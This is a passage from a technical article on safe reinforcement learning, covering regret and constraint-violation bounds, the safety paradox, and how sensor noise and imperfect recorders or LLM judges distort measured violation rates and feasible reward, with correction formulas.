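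Since a coin toss can combine any two policies, the achievable pairs of return and cost form a convex set. Each extra unit of budget therefore raises the best achievable return by at most as much as the one before. In the corridor, the best return is $9.5+0.5d$ for a budget $d$ up to 1, and stays at 10 for larger budgets.

If a policy already uses its whole cost budget, anything that raises its cost, such as a faulty sensor reading, takes it over the limit.

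### Learning when the dangers are unknown

An agent that is still learning does not know which policies are feasible. Theorists measure its progress over $K$ episodes by its cumulative violation and its reward regret,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy it uses in episode $k$. Breaking the limit can make regret negative: a corridor robot that always touches the wall has a regret of −0.45 per episode. If regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, then 100 times as many episodes bring only 10 times as much regret, and the average per episode falls to a tenth.

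Several earlier algorithms had both regret and violation of order $\sqrt K$. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that violation can be much smaller, depending on what the agent knows at the start.

In the first case, the agent knows a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost $c_0$ is below the budget $d$. The algorithm can then achieve zero violation with high probability, with regret of order $\sqrt K$. It first follows only the known policy and uses the data to estimate rewards and costs. It raises both estimates by an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate. The higher reward estimate encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions, while the higher cost estimate keeps it from trying them too soon. Once the estimates are good enough, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest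 estimated return among those whose raised cost estimate is within the budget.

The leading term of the regret bound is proportional to $1/(d-c_0)$, where $d$ is the cost budget and $c_0$ is the cost of a known policy. With a budget of 25, this term is 20 times as large for a known policy with a cost of 24 as for one with a cost of 5.

In the second case, the agent doesn't know a strictly safe policy, but it knows that one exists and how much of the constraint budget it uses. Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that cumulative violation can still stay below a constant, no matter how many episodes the agent runs. Their Lagrangian method starts with a tightened budget and gradually relaxes it as the agent learns.

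Without a known safe policy, some risk is unavoidable. Suppose a machine has two identical-looking buttons, one harmless and one with a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.1. An agent that presses the left button with probability $p$, and otherwise the right one, has an expected cost of $p$ if the left button is harmful and $1-p$ if the right one is. At least one of these is 0.5 or more, so any first policy would be over budget in at least one of the two cases.

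Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, cite a more general proof by Bernasconi and colleagues (2022) that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both stay safe in every episode with high probability and keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes. Stradi and colleagues argue that it is often realistic to assume a known safe policy, because many systems can stay safe by doing nothing. This works for the corridor robot, which can stand still, but not for a drone in flight, which will fall if it switches off its motors.

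*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* proves a similar result for limits that apply at every step. No algorithm can guarantee a total violation below the order of $\sqrt{ST}$ in every problem with $S$ states and $T$ steps, and the paper's algorithm matches this rate. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear gap, the agent can identify unsafe states sooner, and the total violation no longer grows with $T$ apart from logarithmic factors.

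### What a known safe policy is worth

A safe policy is more useful the further its cost stays below the budget $d$. Before each episode, Stradi and colleagues' algorithm chooses at random between the safe policy and a new one. If the new policy's cost might be as high as $w$ and the safe policy's cost is at most $\beta$, the algorithm chooses the safe one with probability $(w-d)/(w-\beta)$. With $d=25$ and $w=45$, a safe policy with a cost of 20 has to run in 80 per cent of episodes, while one with a cost of 5 has to run in only 50 per cent, which leaves more episodes for trying the new policy.

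Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, improve on this by first searching for a safe policy with more room below the budget. The search itself stays within the budget. If the known policy is $m$ below the budget and the safest possible policy is $\rho$ below it, the regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho}+\frac{1}{m\rho}.$$

They also prove that no safe algorithm can guarantee a better rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The second term does not grow with $K$, so a poor starting policy causes a one-off loss, while a small $\rho$ keeps adding to the regret for as long as the agent learns.

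In these results, "zero violation" means only that the mixture's expected cost, averaged over the random choice of policy, stays within the limit. In the example with a safe policy that costs 20, one episode in five follows a policy that may cost 45 on average, and the violation is still zero. The guarantee also does not rule out unsafe steps within any single episode.

### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

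An agent that alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 50 meets a budget of 25 on average but exceeds it in half its episodes. Its signed cumulative violation returns to zero after every second episode. The Lagrangian method can produce this pattern when its penalty weight oscillates. The constant bound of Liu, Zhou and colleagues also allows it, because they sum the signed differences before setting a negative total to zero.

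The strong metrics prevent such cancellation. Strong violation is the positive cumulative violation, which adds up only the excesses over the budget, and strong regret adds up only the shortfalls in reward:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{+}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\,J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big).$$

The change to regret matters because tempting policies earn more reward than the optimal policy that stays within budget. In the ordinary regret sum, episodes that go over budget could therefore offset episodes with poor returns.

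*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) proves that a Lagrangian-type algorithm, FlexDOME, can keep total strong violation nearly constant, with at most logarithmic growth as $K$ increases. In exchange, strong regret is of order $K^{5/6}$, which grows faster than $\sqrt K$. The average shortfall per episode then shrinks as $K^{-1/6}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes a million times as many episodes.

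FlexDOME aims below the budget by a margin $\varepsilon_k$, which shrinks as the agent learns. In simplified form, its bounds for episode $k$ are

$$\text{reward shortfall}\le e_k+b\,\varepsilon_k,\qquad \text{excess cost}\le\max(0,\;e'_k-\varepsilon_k),$$

where $e_k$ and $e'_k$ are the remaining learning errors and $b$ is a constant. A larger margin raises the first bound and lowers the second, so more safety means a weaker guarantee on reward. Once the margin exceeds the error $e'_k$, the excess is zero. The margin must therefore shrink slowly enough to keep covering the error in each episode. For the signed sum, it is enough that all the margins together cover all the errors together. FlexDOME also damps the oscillations in the policy and the penalty weight, which could otherwise exceed the margin.

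The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and a strictly safe policy. The agent does not need to know that policy, but the algorithm requires as input how far below the budget the policy stays. The "near-constant" violation can still be large, because the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode up to a threshold that depends on the problem.

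Strong violation can still miss unsafe episodes, because it uses each policy's expected cost. Suppose an agent always follows the same policy, with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half. The expected cost is 25, so the strong violation is zero, even though half the episodes exceed the budget, as with the alternating policies.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on small random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while two other methods oscillated and accumulated violations. With a fixed limit, it had slightly higher regret than one of those methods. The researchers reduced the margin by a factor of 100,000 because the theoretical value was too cautious, so the experiment did not test the margin that the theorem requires.

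Stradi and colleagues had already achieved a constant sum of excesses without starting from a known safe policy. Their algorithm first searches for a safe policy, then stays within the budget. The bound on the length of the search is proportional to $1/\rho^4$, so halving $\rho$ multiplies the bound by 16. FlexDOME also guarantees that the latest policy becomes safe and nearly optimal, whereas a bound on ordinary regret covers only average performance.

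| Work | What the agent must know | Violation | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, first case | A strictly safe policy and its cost | None in any episode | $\sqrt K$ |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, second case | The cost of a strictly safe policy | Constant, with cancellation | $\sqrt K$ |
| Stradi and colleagues, without a known safe policy | That a strictly safe policy exists | Constant, without cancellation | $\sqrt K$ |
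| Zuo and Stradi | A strictly safe policy and a bound on its cost | None in any episode | $\sqrt K$ |
| Zuo and colleagues | How far below the budget some policy stays | Near-constant, without cancellation | $K^{5/6}$ (strong regret) |

All these guarantees hold with high probability, and all concern expected cost.

### The safety paradox

An agent learns what is dangerous partly from its own violations, so a safer agent has fewer examples to learn from. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. As violations become rare, the agent's estimate of danger may become less accurate, which can make its policy less safe again. Rare rewards are different because an agent that gets better at finding them also collects more examples.

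The estimate is a feasibility function, which measures how dangerous a state is under the current policy. Yang and colleagues use $F(x)=\mathbb E[\gamma^{N}]$, where $N$ is the number of steps from state $x$ to the first violation. With $\gamma=0.97$, as in their experiments, a violation after 10 steps gives 0.74 and one after 100 steps gives 0.05. If no violation ever occurs, $F(x)$ is 0.

Their first theorem concerns states from which the policy eventually breaks the limit. Suppose the agent estimates $F$ by averaging $n$ independent runs from such a state, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $N$. The expected relative error is then at most

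$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}} .$$

The second theorem compares two policies, where the safer one is less likely to move closer to the limit at each step. It shows that the variance $\sigma^2$ is at least as large under the safer policy. The theorem applies to states far from the limit. It assumes that both policies move closer to the limit at least half the time, that a single step changes the distance by at most a fixed amount, and that the time spent on the first stage of the approach is only weakly correlated with the time spent on the rest. A safer policy also takes longer to reach the limit, so both $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ raise the error bound.

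A random walk shows the effect. Suppose an agent starts 10 steps from the limit and moves one step towards it with probability $p$, or one step away otherwise. For $p=0.9$, it takes 12.5 steps on average to reach the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.7. For the safer value $p=0.6$, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 35. With 100 runs and $\gamma=0.97$, the error bound rises from about 2 per cent to over 500 per cent. The typical actual error, which can be calculated exactly here, rises only from 0.8 per cent to 6 per cent.

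The theorems therefore show that the guarantee gets weaker, not that the estimate must get worse. They also do not prove that a less accurate estimate leads to a less safe policy. The paradox seems less serious for algorithms that add an allowance for uncertainty to the cost, such as the first one by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, because these become more cautious when data are scarce.

### Collecting violations on purpose

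Yang and colleagues propose feasible dual policy iteration, which trains a second policy to break the limit. When the agent rates more than 95 per cent of its recent situations as safe, the second policy starts collecting half of the data. A penalty keeps it similar to the main policy, so that it finds violations the main policy might also commit. The training then reweights the data to correct for their coming from two policies.

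The tests covered 14 simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five training runs per task. Averaged over the tasks, the method had the lowest cost of the nine compared, and its return was almost equal to the highest. Violations made up less than 1 per cent of the stored data in nearly all tasks without the second policy, and adding it made the share about ten times as high in most of them. The errors in the feasibility estimates were also smaller with the second policy in the four tasks where they were checked.

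The table gives results from the last tenth of training. Cost is the average number of violating steps per episode.

| Task | Cost without second policy | Cost with it | Return without it | Return with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |

In PointGoal and Walker2d, the lower cost came with a slightly lower return, while in PointPush and Hopper both measures improved. The cost differences in PointPush and Hopper are uncertain because the results varied widely between runs. SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method, also had a cost of 0.09 in PointGoal, but its return was only 14.7.

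More deliberate violations can raise the average cost. On eight of the tasks, Yang and colleagues let the second policy start when the agent rated only half of its situations as safe. The average cost, relative to a standard method without constraints, rose from 0.003 to 0.020. They suggest this happened because the data had become too different from what the main policy would encounter.

The method suits training in a simulator, because on a physical robot the second policy would cause damage. The method would also have a high cost rate, the measure Ray and colleagues proposed, if that rate included the deliberate violations.

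### When reward and safety do not conflict

A problem is not tempting if a policy can earn the highest possible return within the budget. Suppose the corridor robot also lost two points of reward for touching the wall. Stopping short would then earn 9.5 and touching the wall only 8, so an algorithm that ignores the constraint could find the safe policy. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that such problems do not need safe reinforcement learning if only the finished policy matters. The agent may still touch the wall while it learns. If a safe and an unsafe policy tie for the highest return, it may end up with the unsafe one.

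A large enough budget also stops a problem from being tempting, but it doesn't necessarily prevent harm. In the original corridor with a budget of 1, a policy that touches the wall in every episode is feasible. No other policy earns more, so the problem is no longer tempting, even though the robot still hits the wall every time.

Even in a tempting problem, reward and safety can improve together while the agent's policy is still suboptimal. Pandit and colleagues recalculate the penalty weight in each round from the current cost estimates, so that staying below the cost limit in earlier rounds cannot offset a new excess. They tested this by choosing controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building. The sum of excesses was 6 to 9 times lower than with methods that carry the weight over between rounds, and the regret was lower or comparable.

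Whether feasible reward conflicts with safety also depends on how feasible reward is defined. Suppose the corridor robot aims to stop a certain distance from the wall, but the slippery floor adds Gaussian variation to its stopping point, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The results are as follows.

| Safety margin | Violation rate | Mean return of clean episodes, $F_{\text{clean}}$ | Violating episodes count as zero, $F_{\text{zero}}$ |
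|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 15.9% | 9.87 | 8.31 |
| 0.2 m | 2.3% | 9.79 | 9.57 |
| 0.3 m | 0.1% | 9.70 | 9.69 |
| 0.4 m | 0.003% | 9.60 | 9.60 |

Increasing the margin from 0.1 to 0.3 metres improves both metrics, lowering the violation rate and raising $F_{\text{zero}}$. At 0.4 metres, the violation rate is lower still, but $F_{\text{zero}}$ falls too. $F_{\text{clean}}$ falls with every increase in the margin, so a study that uses it would find a trade-off with the violation rate at every step.

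## Theory: how observation noise distorts both metrics

Observation noise can change the violation rate in two ways. If the robot acts on a wrong reading, the number of true violations can change. If the wrong reading is used only to record violations, only the recorded number can change. Either effect can raise the plotted rate, but only the first puts the robot or anyone near it in more danger.

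The corridor robot illustrates both effects. Suppose the floor no longer slips, but the robot's range finder has zero-mean Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ metres. All the corridor numbers are illustrative.

### Noise in the reading that steers the robot

The robot measures its distance to the wall once, then rolls forward to stop at a safety margin $m$. If the reading is 0.1 metres too long, the robot stops 0.1 metres closer to the wall than planned. It touches the wall if the error exceeds $m$, so the true violation rate is

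$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Safety margin | True violation rate | Return at the planned stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 10.00 |
| 0.128 m | 10% | 9.87 |
| 0.233 m | 1% | 9.77 |
| 0.309 m | 0.1% | 9.69 |

To be safer, the robot must give up distance, and therefore reward. Lowering the violation rate from 10 to 1 per cent reduces return by about 0.10 points and prevents nine violations per 100 episodes. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 per cent reduces return by another 0.08 points but prevents only 0.9 violations per 100 episodes, so the robot loses about seven times as much reward for each violation prevented.

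The margin needed for a given violation rate is proportional to $\sigma$, so using a sensor with half the error halves the margin, as does averaging four readings with independent errors. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset. If every reading is 0.1 metres too long, a robot with a margin of 0.233 metres touches the wall in 9 per cent of episodes instead of 1 per cent.

Industrial inspectors use the same formula. The guide by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) gives the probability that an item is within an upper limit $T$ as $\Phi((T-y)/u)$, where $y$ is the best estimate of the measured quantity and $u$ is its standard uncertainty. If the inspector knew little about the item beforehand, $y$ is the reading. Otherwise, $y$ should combine the reading with what the inspector already knew, as a robot does when it filters a series of readings.

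### How much cost a bounded error can add

The corridor formula applies to one way of turning a reading into a movement. Liu, Guo and colleagues derive a more general bound for observation errors of size at most $\varepsilon$. They assume the policy is smooth, meaning that an error of size $e$ changes its action probabilities by at most $Le$. They measure this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions.

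If the policy misreads a single state $s$ and sees correctly afterwards, its expected cost from that state rises by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\, C\left(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $C$ is the highest possible cost of a step and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The paper concludes from the $p_s$ term that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. However, $p_s$ is at most 1, while the other term is 99 for $\gamma=0.99$, so keeping a distance barely changes the bound.

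When the errors can occur at every step, a policy that meets the budget $d$ without noise has an expected cost of at most

$$d+2L\varepsilon\, C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The added cost shrinks to zero as the errors get smaller or the policy reacts less to its observations. A policy that ignores its observations has $L=0$, so noise does not affect it, but it also cannot react to the wall.

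For realistic errors, the bound can be too loose to use. Suppose the corridor robot chooses at random between rolling and stopping, and its probability of rolling falls steadily from 1 to 0 over half a metre. Then $L$ is 2 per metre, and errors of up to 0.1 metres give $L\varepsilon=0.2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $C=1$, the bound on the added cost is above 300,000, although an episode's discounted cost can never exceed 100. Guaranteeing an added cost of at most 1 would require errors below about 0.025 millimetres. The bound does not cover a deterministic policy that responds to small changes in distance, because two different actions have a total variation distance of 1 however similar the readings are.

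Liu, Guo and colleagues also prove, without assuming smoothness, that if an observation error raises the optimal policy's return, it also makes the policy unsafe, because tempting policies always exceed the budget. The same argument covers random errors that are independent at each step, since a policy acting on such readings is equivalent to another randomised policy acting on the true state. A rise in return after a sensor fault can therefore indicate a constraint violation. An error that leaves the return unchanged can still cause a violation, since the optimal policy already uses the whole budget.

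They also prove that a fixed rule for choosing the error in each state can do as much damage as any random rule with the same size limit, so a policy that stays within budget under the worst fixed rule also does so under random errors within that limit. Gaussian noise, however, has no size limit. If the limit $\varepsilon$ is set at three standard deviations, about 0.27 per cent of readings have errors that exceed it, or nearly three readings in a 1,000-step episode.

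### Noise in the reading that keeps the record

Suppose that the robot always stays exactly 0.3 metres short of a line on the floor, while a separate noisy sensor checks whether it has crossed. The sensor reports a violation whenever its error is more than 0.3 metres towards the line. This happens in $\Phi(-3)$, or about 0.135 per cent, of steps, even though the true violation rate is zero.

The per-step rate is barely wrong, but the per-episode rate can be far off, because a single false flag marks the whole episode. With independent errors, the share of safe episodes of length $T$ that receive at least one flag is

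$$1-(1-0.00135)^{T},$$

which is about 13 per cent for 100 steps and 74 per cent for 1,000. The same robot with the same sensor therefore seems much more dangerous in a longer test.

The per-episode rate depends on whether the errors in different readings are independent, as well as on the noise level. If the sensor has one random offset per episode, such as a calibration error at the start, the readings in that episode are all right or all wrong, and 0.135 per cent of episodes are falsely flagged whatever their length. Real sensors may have both independent errors and a shared offset.

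The recorder can also miss violations. The sensor places the robot on the safe side in 31 per cent of steps when it is 0.05 metres past the line, but in only 0.135 per cent when it is 0.3 metres past. Small violations are therefore the hardest to detect, and policies that earn their reward close to a limit are likely to produce many of them.

In JCGM's terms, the risk of accepting an item that breaks the limit is the consumer's risk, and the risk of rejecting one that meets it is the producer's risk. Moving the threshold reduces one risk but increases the other. If the recorder flags every reading less than 0.1 metres short of the line, it misses the robot 0.05 metres past the line in only 7 per cent of steps, but it flags the safe robot in 2.3 per cent of steps instead of 0.135 per cent.

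### When one sensor steers and records

The two effects can cancel in the recorded violation rate even though the robot still violates the constraint. Suppose the corridor robot stops when its reading matches the planned margin, and the recorder uses the same reading to check for contact. An ideal controller always matches its reading to the plan, so the recorder never reports a violation. With a margin of zero, the robot actually touches the wall in half of its episodes, but the recorded violation rate is 0 per cent.

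Training can make this worse. A Lagrangian method that computes its cost from the same reading would record no cost, so nothing would stop the robot from reducing its margin to zero.

A second, independent sensor would reveal these contacts, but its own error also affects the count. If that error also has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the measured gap to the wall combines two independent errors, and the recorded violation rate is $\Phi(-m/(\sqrt2\,\sigma))$. With a margin of 0.233 metres, the second sensor records violations in about 5 per cent of episodes, while the true rate is 1 per cent.

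### From the true rate to the recorded rate and back

A recorder's errors can be summed up in two numbers. Its sensitivity $S_e$ is the share of true violations that it records, and its specificity $S_p$ is the share of safe cases that it records as safe. If the true violation rate is $v$, the recorded rate is

$$p=v\,S_e+(1-v)(1-S_p).$$

If 1,000 episodes have a true violation rate of 2 per cent, a recorder with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.97 will, on average, flag 18 of the 20 unsafe episodes and 29.4 of the 980 safe ones. The recorded rate is then 4.74 per cent, more than twice the true rate, and over 60 per cent of the flagged episodes are safe.

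Solving the equation for $v$ gives the correction

$$\hat v=\frac{p+S_p-1}{S_e+S_p-1}.$$

In the example, the formula gives $(0.0474-0.03)/0.87=0.02$, the true rate. It comes from a 1978 paper on disease screening by Rogan and Gladen. Researchers now also use it when one language model grades another's answers, since the grader makes the same two kinds of mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the estimate is unbiased if the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. In practice, researchers must estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of cases for which they know the truth.

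The error rates must also be measured over the same unit as the violation rate. In the example with the line on the floor, the recorder has a specificity of 99.87 per cent per step, but only 87 per cent per 100-step episode and 26 per cent per 1,000-step episode. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies language models that check the work of automated transaction agents, mixes units in its correction by combining a sensitivity measured per error pattern with a violation rate per conversational turn. It therefore presents its estimate, a true rate three to six times the recorded one, only as a rough illustration.

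### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to nearly 1, because it divides by a number close to zero. If the sum is 1.87, an error of one percentage point in the recorded rate changes the result by about 1.1 points. If the sum is 1.1, the same error changes the result by 10 points. If the sum is exactly 1, the recorder flags safe and unsafe cases at the same rate, so its flags contain no information about the true violation rate.

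For example, the robot that steers and records with the same reading has a recorder that never flags a violation, so the recorder's sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1. *Catching One in Five* argues that a recorded rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without independent human data, which are needed to establish the sensitivity. If earlier tests had shown a sensitivity of 0.9, no flags in 500 independent episodes would put the true rate below about 0.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

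When violations are rare, small errors in the estimated specificity also change the corrected rate much more than similar errors in the sensitivity. Suppose the recorded rate is 4.74 per cent, as before, and the estimated sensitivity is 0.9. The corrected rate is 2.0 per cent if the estimated specificity is 0.97, 3.1 per cent if it is 0.98, and 0.9 per cent if it is 0.96. With the specificity at 0.97, lowering the sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the corrected rate only to 2.3 per cent.

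*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how uncertain a specificity estimate can be. The study used a classifier to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and estimated its specificity as 0.968 from 94 pairs. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 2 per cent violation rate in the example. To account for this uncertainty, the study resampled the calibration results along with the data when calculating confidence intervals.

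If the recorded rate is below $1-S_p$, the formula gives a negative number, which the reviewer study sets to zero. A safe robot would often get this result by chance, but a robot with rare violations might too, so a corrected rate of zero is not evidence of perfect safety. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, avoids the problem by applying the correction only within a preselected group of reports. About 78 per cent of the checked reports in that group were true cases, so false flags mattered much less.

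The correction can also favour the wrong method if researchers apply the same error rates to both. Suppose method A stays 0.3 metres short of the line in 98 per cent of steps and is far past it in the other 2 per cent, where the recorder detects every violation. Method B always stays 0.15 metres short. The recorder flags A in 2.1 per cent of steps and B in 6.7 per cent, because B's safe position is closer to the line. Correcting both with the specificity measured for A gives 2.0 per cent for A and 6.6 per cent for B, although B never violates the constraint.

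*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two language models answered biology questions, and a third graded their answers. The grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for the other's. Correcting both models' results with the grader's error rates for just one of them produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, this shared correction was less accurate than no correction when the error rates differed enough.

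Fiedler recommends checking the error rates separately for each model, and finds that another estimator is more stable. This estimator starts with the true rate in a hand-checked sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the recorded rates in the full data and in the sample. A robotics laboratory could do the same by tracking some episodes of each method with an accurate camera system. When the recorder is poor, the estimate relies mostly on the checked episodes and avoids dividing by a small number.

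### Bias in feasible reward

Recording errors also affect feasible reward, because the record determines which rewards count. False flags remove reward that the robot earned safely, while missed violations add reward that it earned by breaking the limit. The size of the bias depends on how a study defines feasible reward.

Suppose a policy never violates its limit and earns one point per step for 1,000 steps. If the recorder has an independent 0.135 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each step as a violation, the average results are as follows.

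| Version of feasible reward | True value | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before violation, $F_{\text{before}}$ | 1,000 | 548 |
| Mean of clean episodes, $F_{\text{clean}}$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Violating episodes count as zero, $F_{\text{zero}}$ | 1,000 | 259 |

$F_{\text{clean}}$ is correct here only because every episode has the same return. Suppose instead that the robot waits for 100 steps at its stopping point, 0.3 metres short of the line in half its episodes and 0.15 metres short in the other half. The returns are 9.70 and 9.85, so the true mean is 9.775. The recorder leaves 87 per cent of the 0.3-metre episodes unflagged but only 0.1 per cent of the 0.15-metre episodes, so the recorded mean is 9.70. False flags are most common near the limit, where safe behaviour may earn the most.

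Missed violations push the result the other way if breaking the limit pays. In the earlier comparison of policies A and B, the true scores were 50 and 85 with violating episodes counted as zero. A's return was 100 in its safe episodes and 200 in the unsafe half. For a recorder with sensitivity $S_e$ and specificity $S_p$ per episode, the recorded score is

$$\hat F_{\text{zero}}=(1-v)\,S_p\,R_{\text{safe}}+v\,(1-S_e)\,R_{\text{unsafe}},$$

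where $R_{\text{safe}}$ and $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the mean returns of truly safe and truly unsafe episodes.

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.97, A scores 58.5 and B scores 82.5, so B is still ahead. But if the recorder misses more than about 34 per cent of the unsafe episodes, A overtakes B. A's recorded violation rate also falls, so A appears to improve on both metrics although its behaviour has not changed.

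Researchers can undo this bias if they also keep the returns of the flagged episodes. Let $U$ be the total return of the unflagged episodes and $G$ that of the flagged ones, each divided by the number of all episodes. Then

$$F_{\text{zero}}=\frac{S_e\,U-(1-S_e)\,G}{S_e+S_p-1}.$$

For policy A, $U$ is 58.5 and $G$ is 91.5, which gives the true score of 50. The formula has the same weaknesses as the correction for the violation rate. It also assumes that the recorder's errors are unrelated to the return within the safe episodes and within the unsafe ones. If a study publishes only the recorded feasible reward, readers lack $G$ and cannot correct the result.

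### Guarantees with noisy constraint readings

A correction estimates how many violations have already occurred. An algorithm that must keep the violation rate below a limit while it learns has a harder task, because it must decide what to try next using a record that may be wrong.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) studies this for Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings of a system by trying them one at a time. A setting is unsafe if its safety value is below zero. The violation rate is the share of the $T$ trials that use an unsafe setting, and the aim is to keep it at or below a target $\alpha$.

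With exact safety readings, their algorithm can guarantee this with certainty. It counts the violations so far and becomes more cautious as they exceed the allowed number. Once the excess reaches a threshold, the algorithm uses only settings known to be safe at the start, so the count cannot rise further. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $T=50$, at most 15 trials are unsafe.

Noisy readings make the count unreliable, since an unsafe setting may appear safe. The algorithm can then guarantee only that

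$$\Pr(\text{violation rate}\le\alpha)\;\ge\;1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. To achieve this, it counts a trial as a violation whenever the reading is below a positive threshold $\omega$ instead of zero. It sets $\omega$ high enough that the noise in a single trial exceeds it with probability at most $1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the noise then hides none of the unsafe trials, so the cautious count is at least as high as the true one.

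For $\delta=0.1$, $T=50$ trials and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.29. For 5,000 trials it is 0.41, so a search 100 times longer raises the threshold by only about 0.12. The threshold reduces reward because it makes the algorithm treat some safe settings as violations. With 50 trials, the algorithm counts a setting with a true safety value of 0.29 as unsafe about half the time.

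Zhang and colleagues assume that errors in different trials are independent, but this makes little difference to the result. Without independence, the probability that the noise exceeds the threshold in at least one of the 50 trials is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, about 10.5 per cent instead of 10. The algorithm depends much more on an accurate estimate of how often large errors occur. They show how to estimate this from samples of the noise, with an allowance for sampling error. In the example, their formula would require more than 300,000 samples to make the allowance small enough at 95 per cent confidence.

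Other researchers have made the same change from certain to probabilistic constraints, according to the overview in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026). In reinforcement learning, an agent makes many decisions per episode, so the risk adds up. The safety layer in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) lets the learned policy act only if a backup controller could probably bring the machine back to a safe region afterwards. Each step has a small permitted probability of failure, and these probabilities must add up to the limit for the whole episode.

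A total risk of 5 per cent over 1,000 steps allows 0.005 per cent per step. If a robot's measured distance from a limit had an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres at each step, the robot would need a margin of 0.39 metres, compared with 0.16 metres for a 5 per cent risk in a single step. Goodall's guarantee also assumes that the backup controller keeps the machine in its safe region whatever the sensor noise. This assumption is hard to satisfy exactly under Gaussian noise, because a reading can always be wrong enough to make a controller that relies on it take the wrong action.

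Noisy safety readings can also change the standard for judging reward. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) considers an agent that must keep a safety value $g(x)$ at or above a limit $h$ but can estimate $g(x)$ only to within $\varepsilon$. The paper compares the agent with the best action for which $g(x)\ge h+\varepsilon$, rather than with the best safe action. In the corridor, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 metres would lower this standard by 0.1 points per episode. An agent could therefore have zero regret after 1,000 episodes and still have earned 100 points less than a robot that knew the limit perfectly.

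A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more exploration. The proof by Amani and colleagues requires the variance of the safety estimate at the best action to fall to a level proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If the agent averaged independent readings of that action, it would need about four times as many readings to halve $\varepsilon$.

### Guarantees under partial observability

Under partial observability, the best policy may depend on everything the agent has observed and done, which is usually too much to store or learn from. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) give the agent a window of the current observation and the last $\ell$ actions and observations. They treat each possible window as a state of an ordinary CMDP, then train a policy with a Lagrangian method.

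Leaving out older observations changes both the estimated reward and the estimated cost, so a policy that is feasible in the simplified problem may be infeasible in the real one. The paper limits this error by assuming that old information fades. Suppose two agents have different beliefs about the state, then take the same action and make the same observation. The difference between their beliefs must shrink to at most a fraction $\beta<1$ of what it was. With rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the error in the expected return and the expected cost is then at most

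$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{2\beta^{\ell}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Tightening the budget from $d$ to $d-\Delta_\ell$ guarantees that every policy feasible in the simplified problem is also feasible in the real one. It also excludes some safe policies, which can lower the return.

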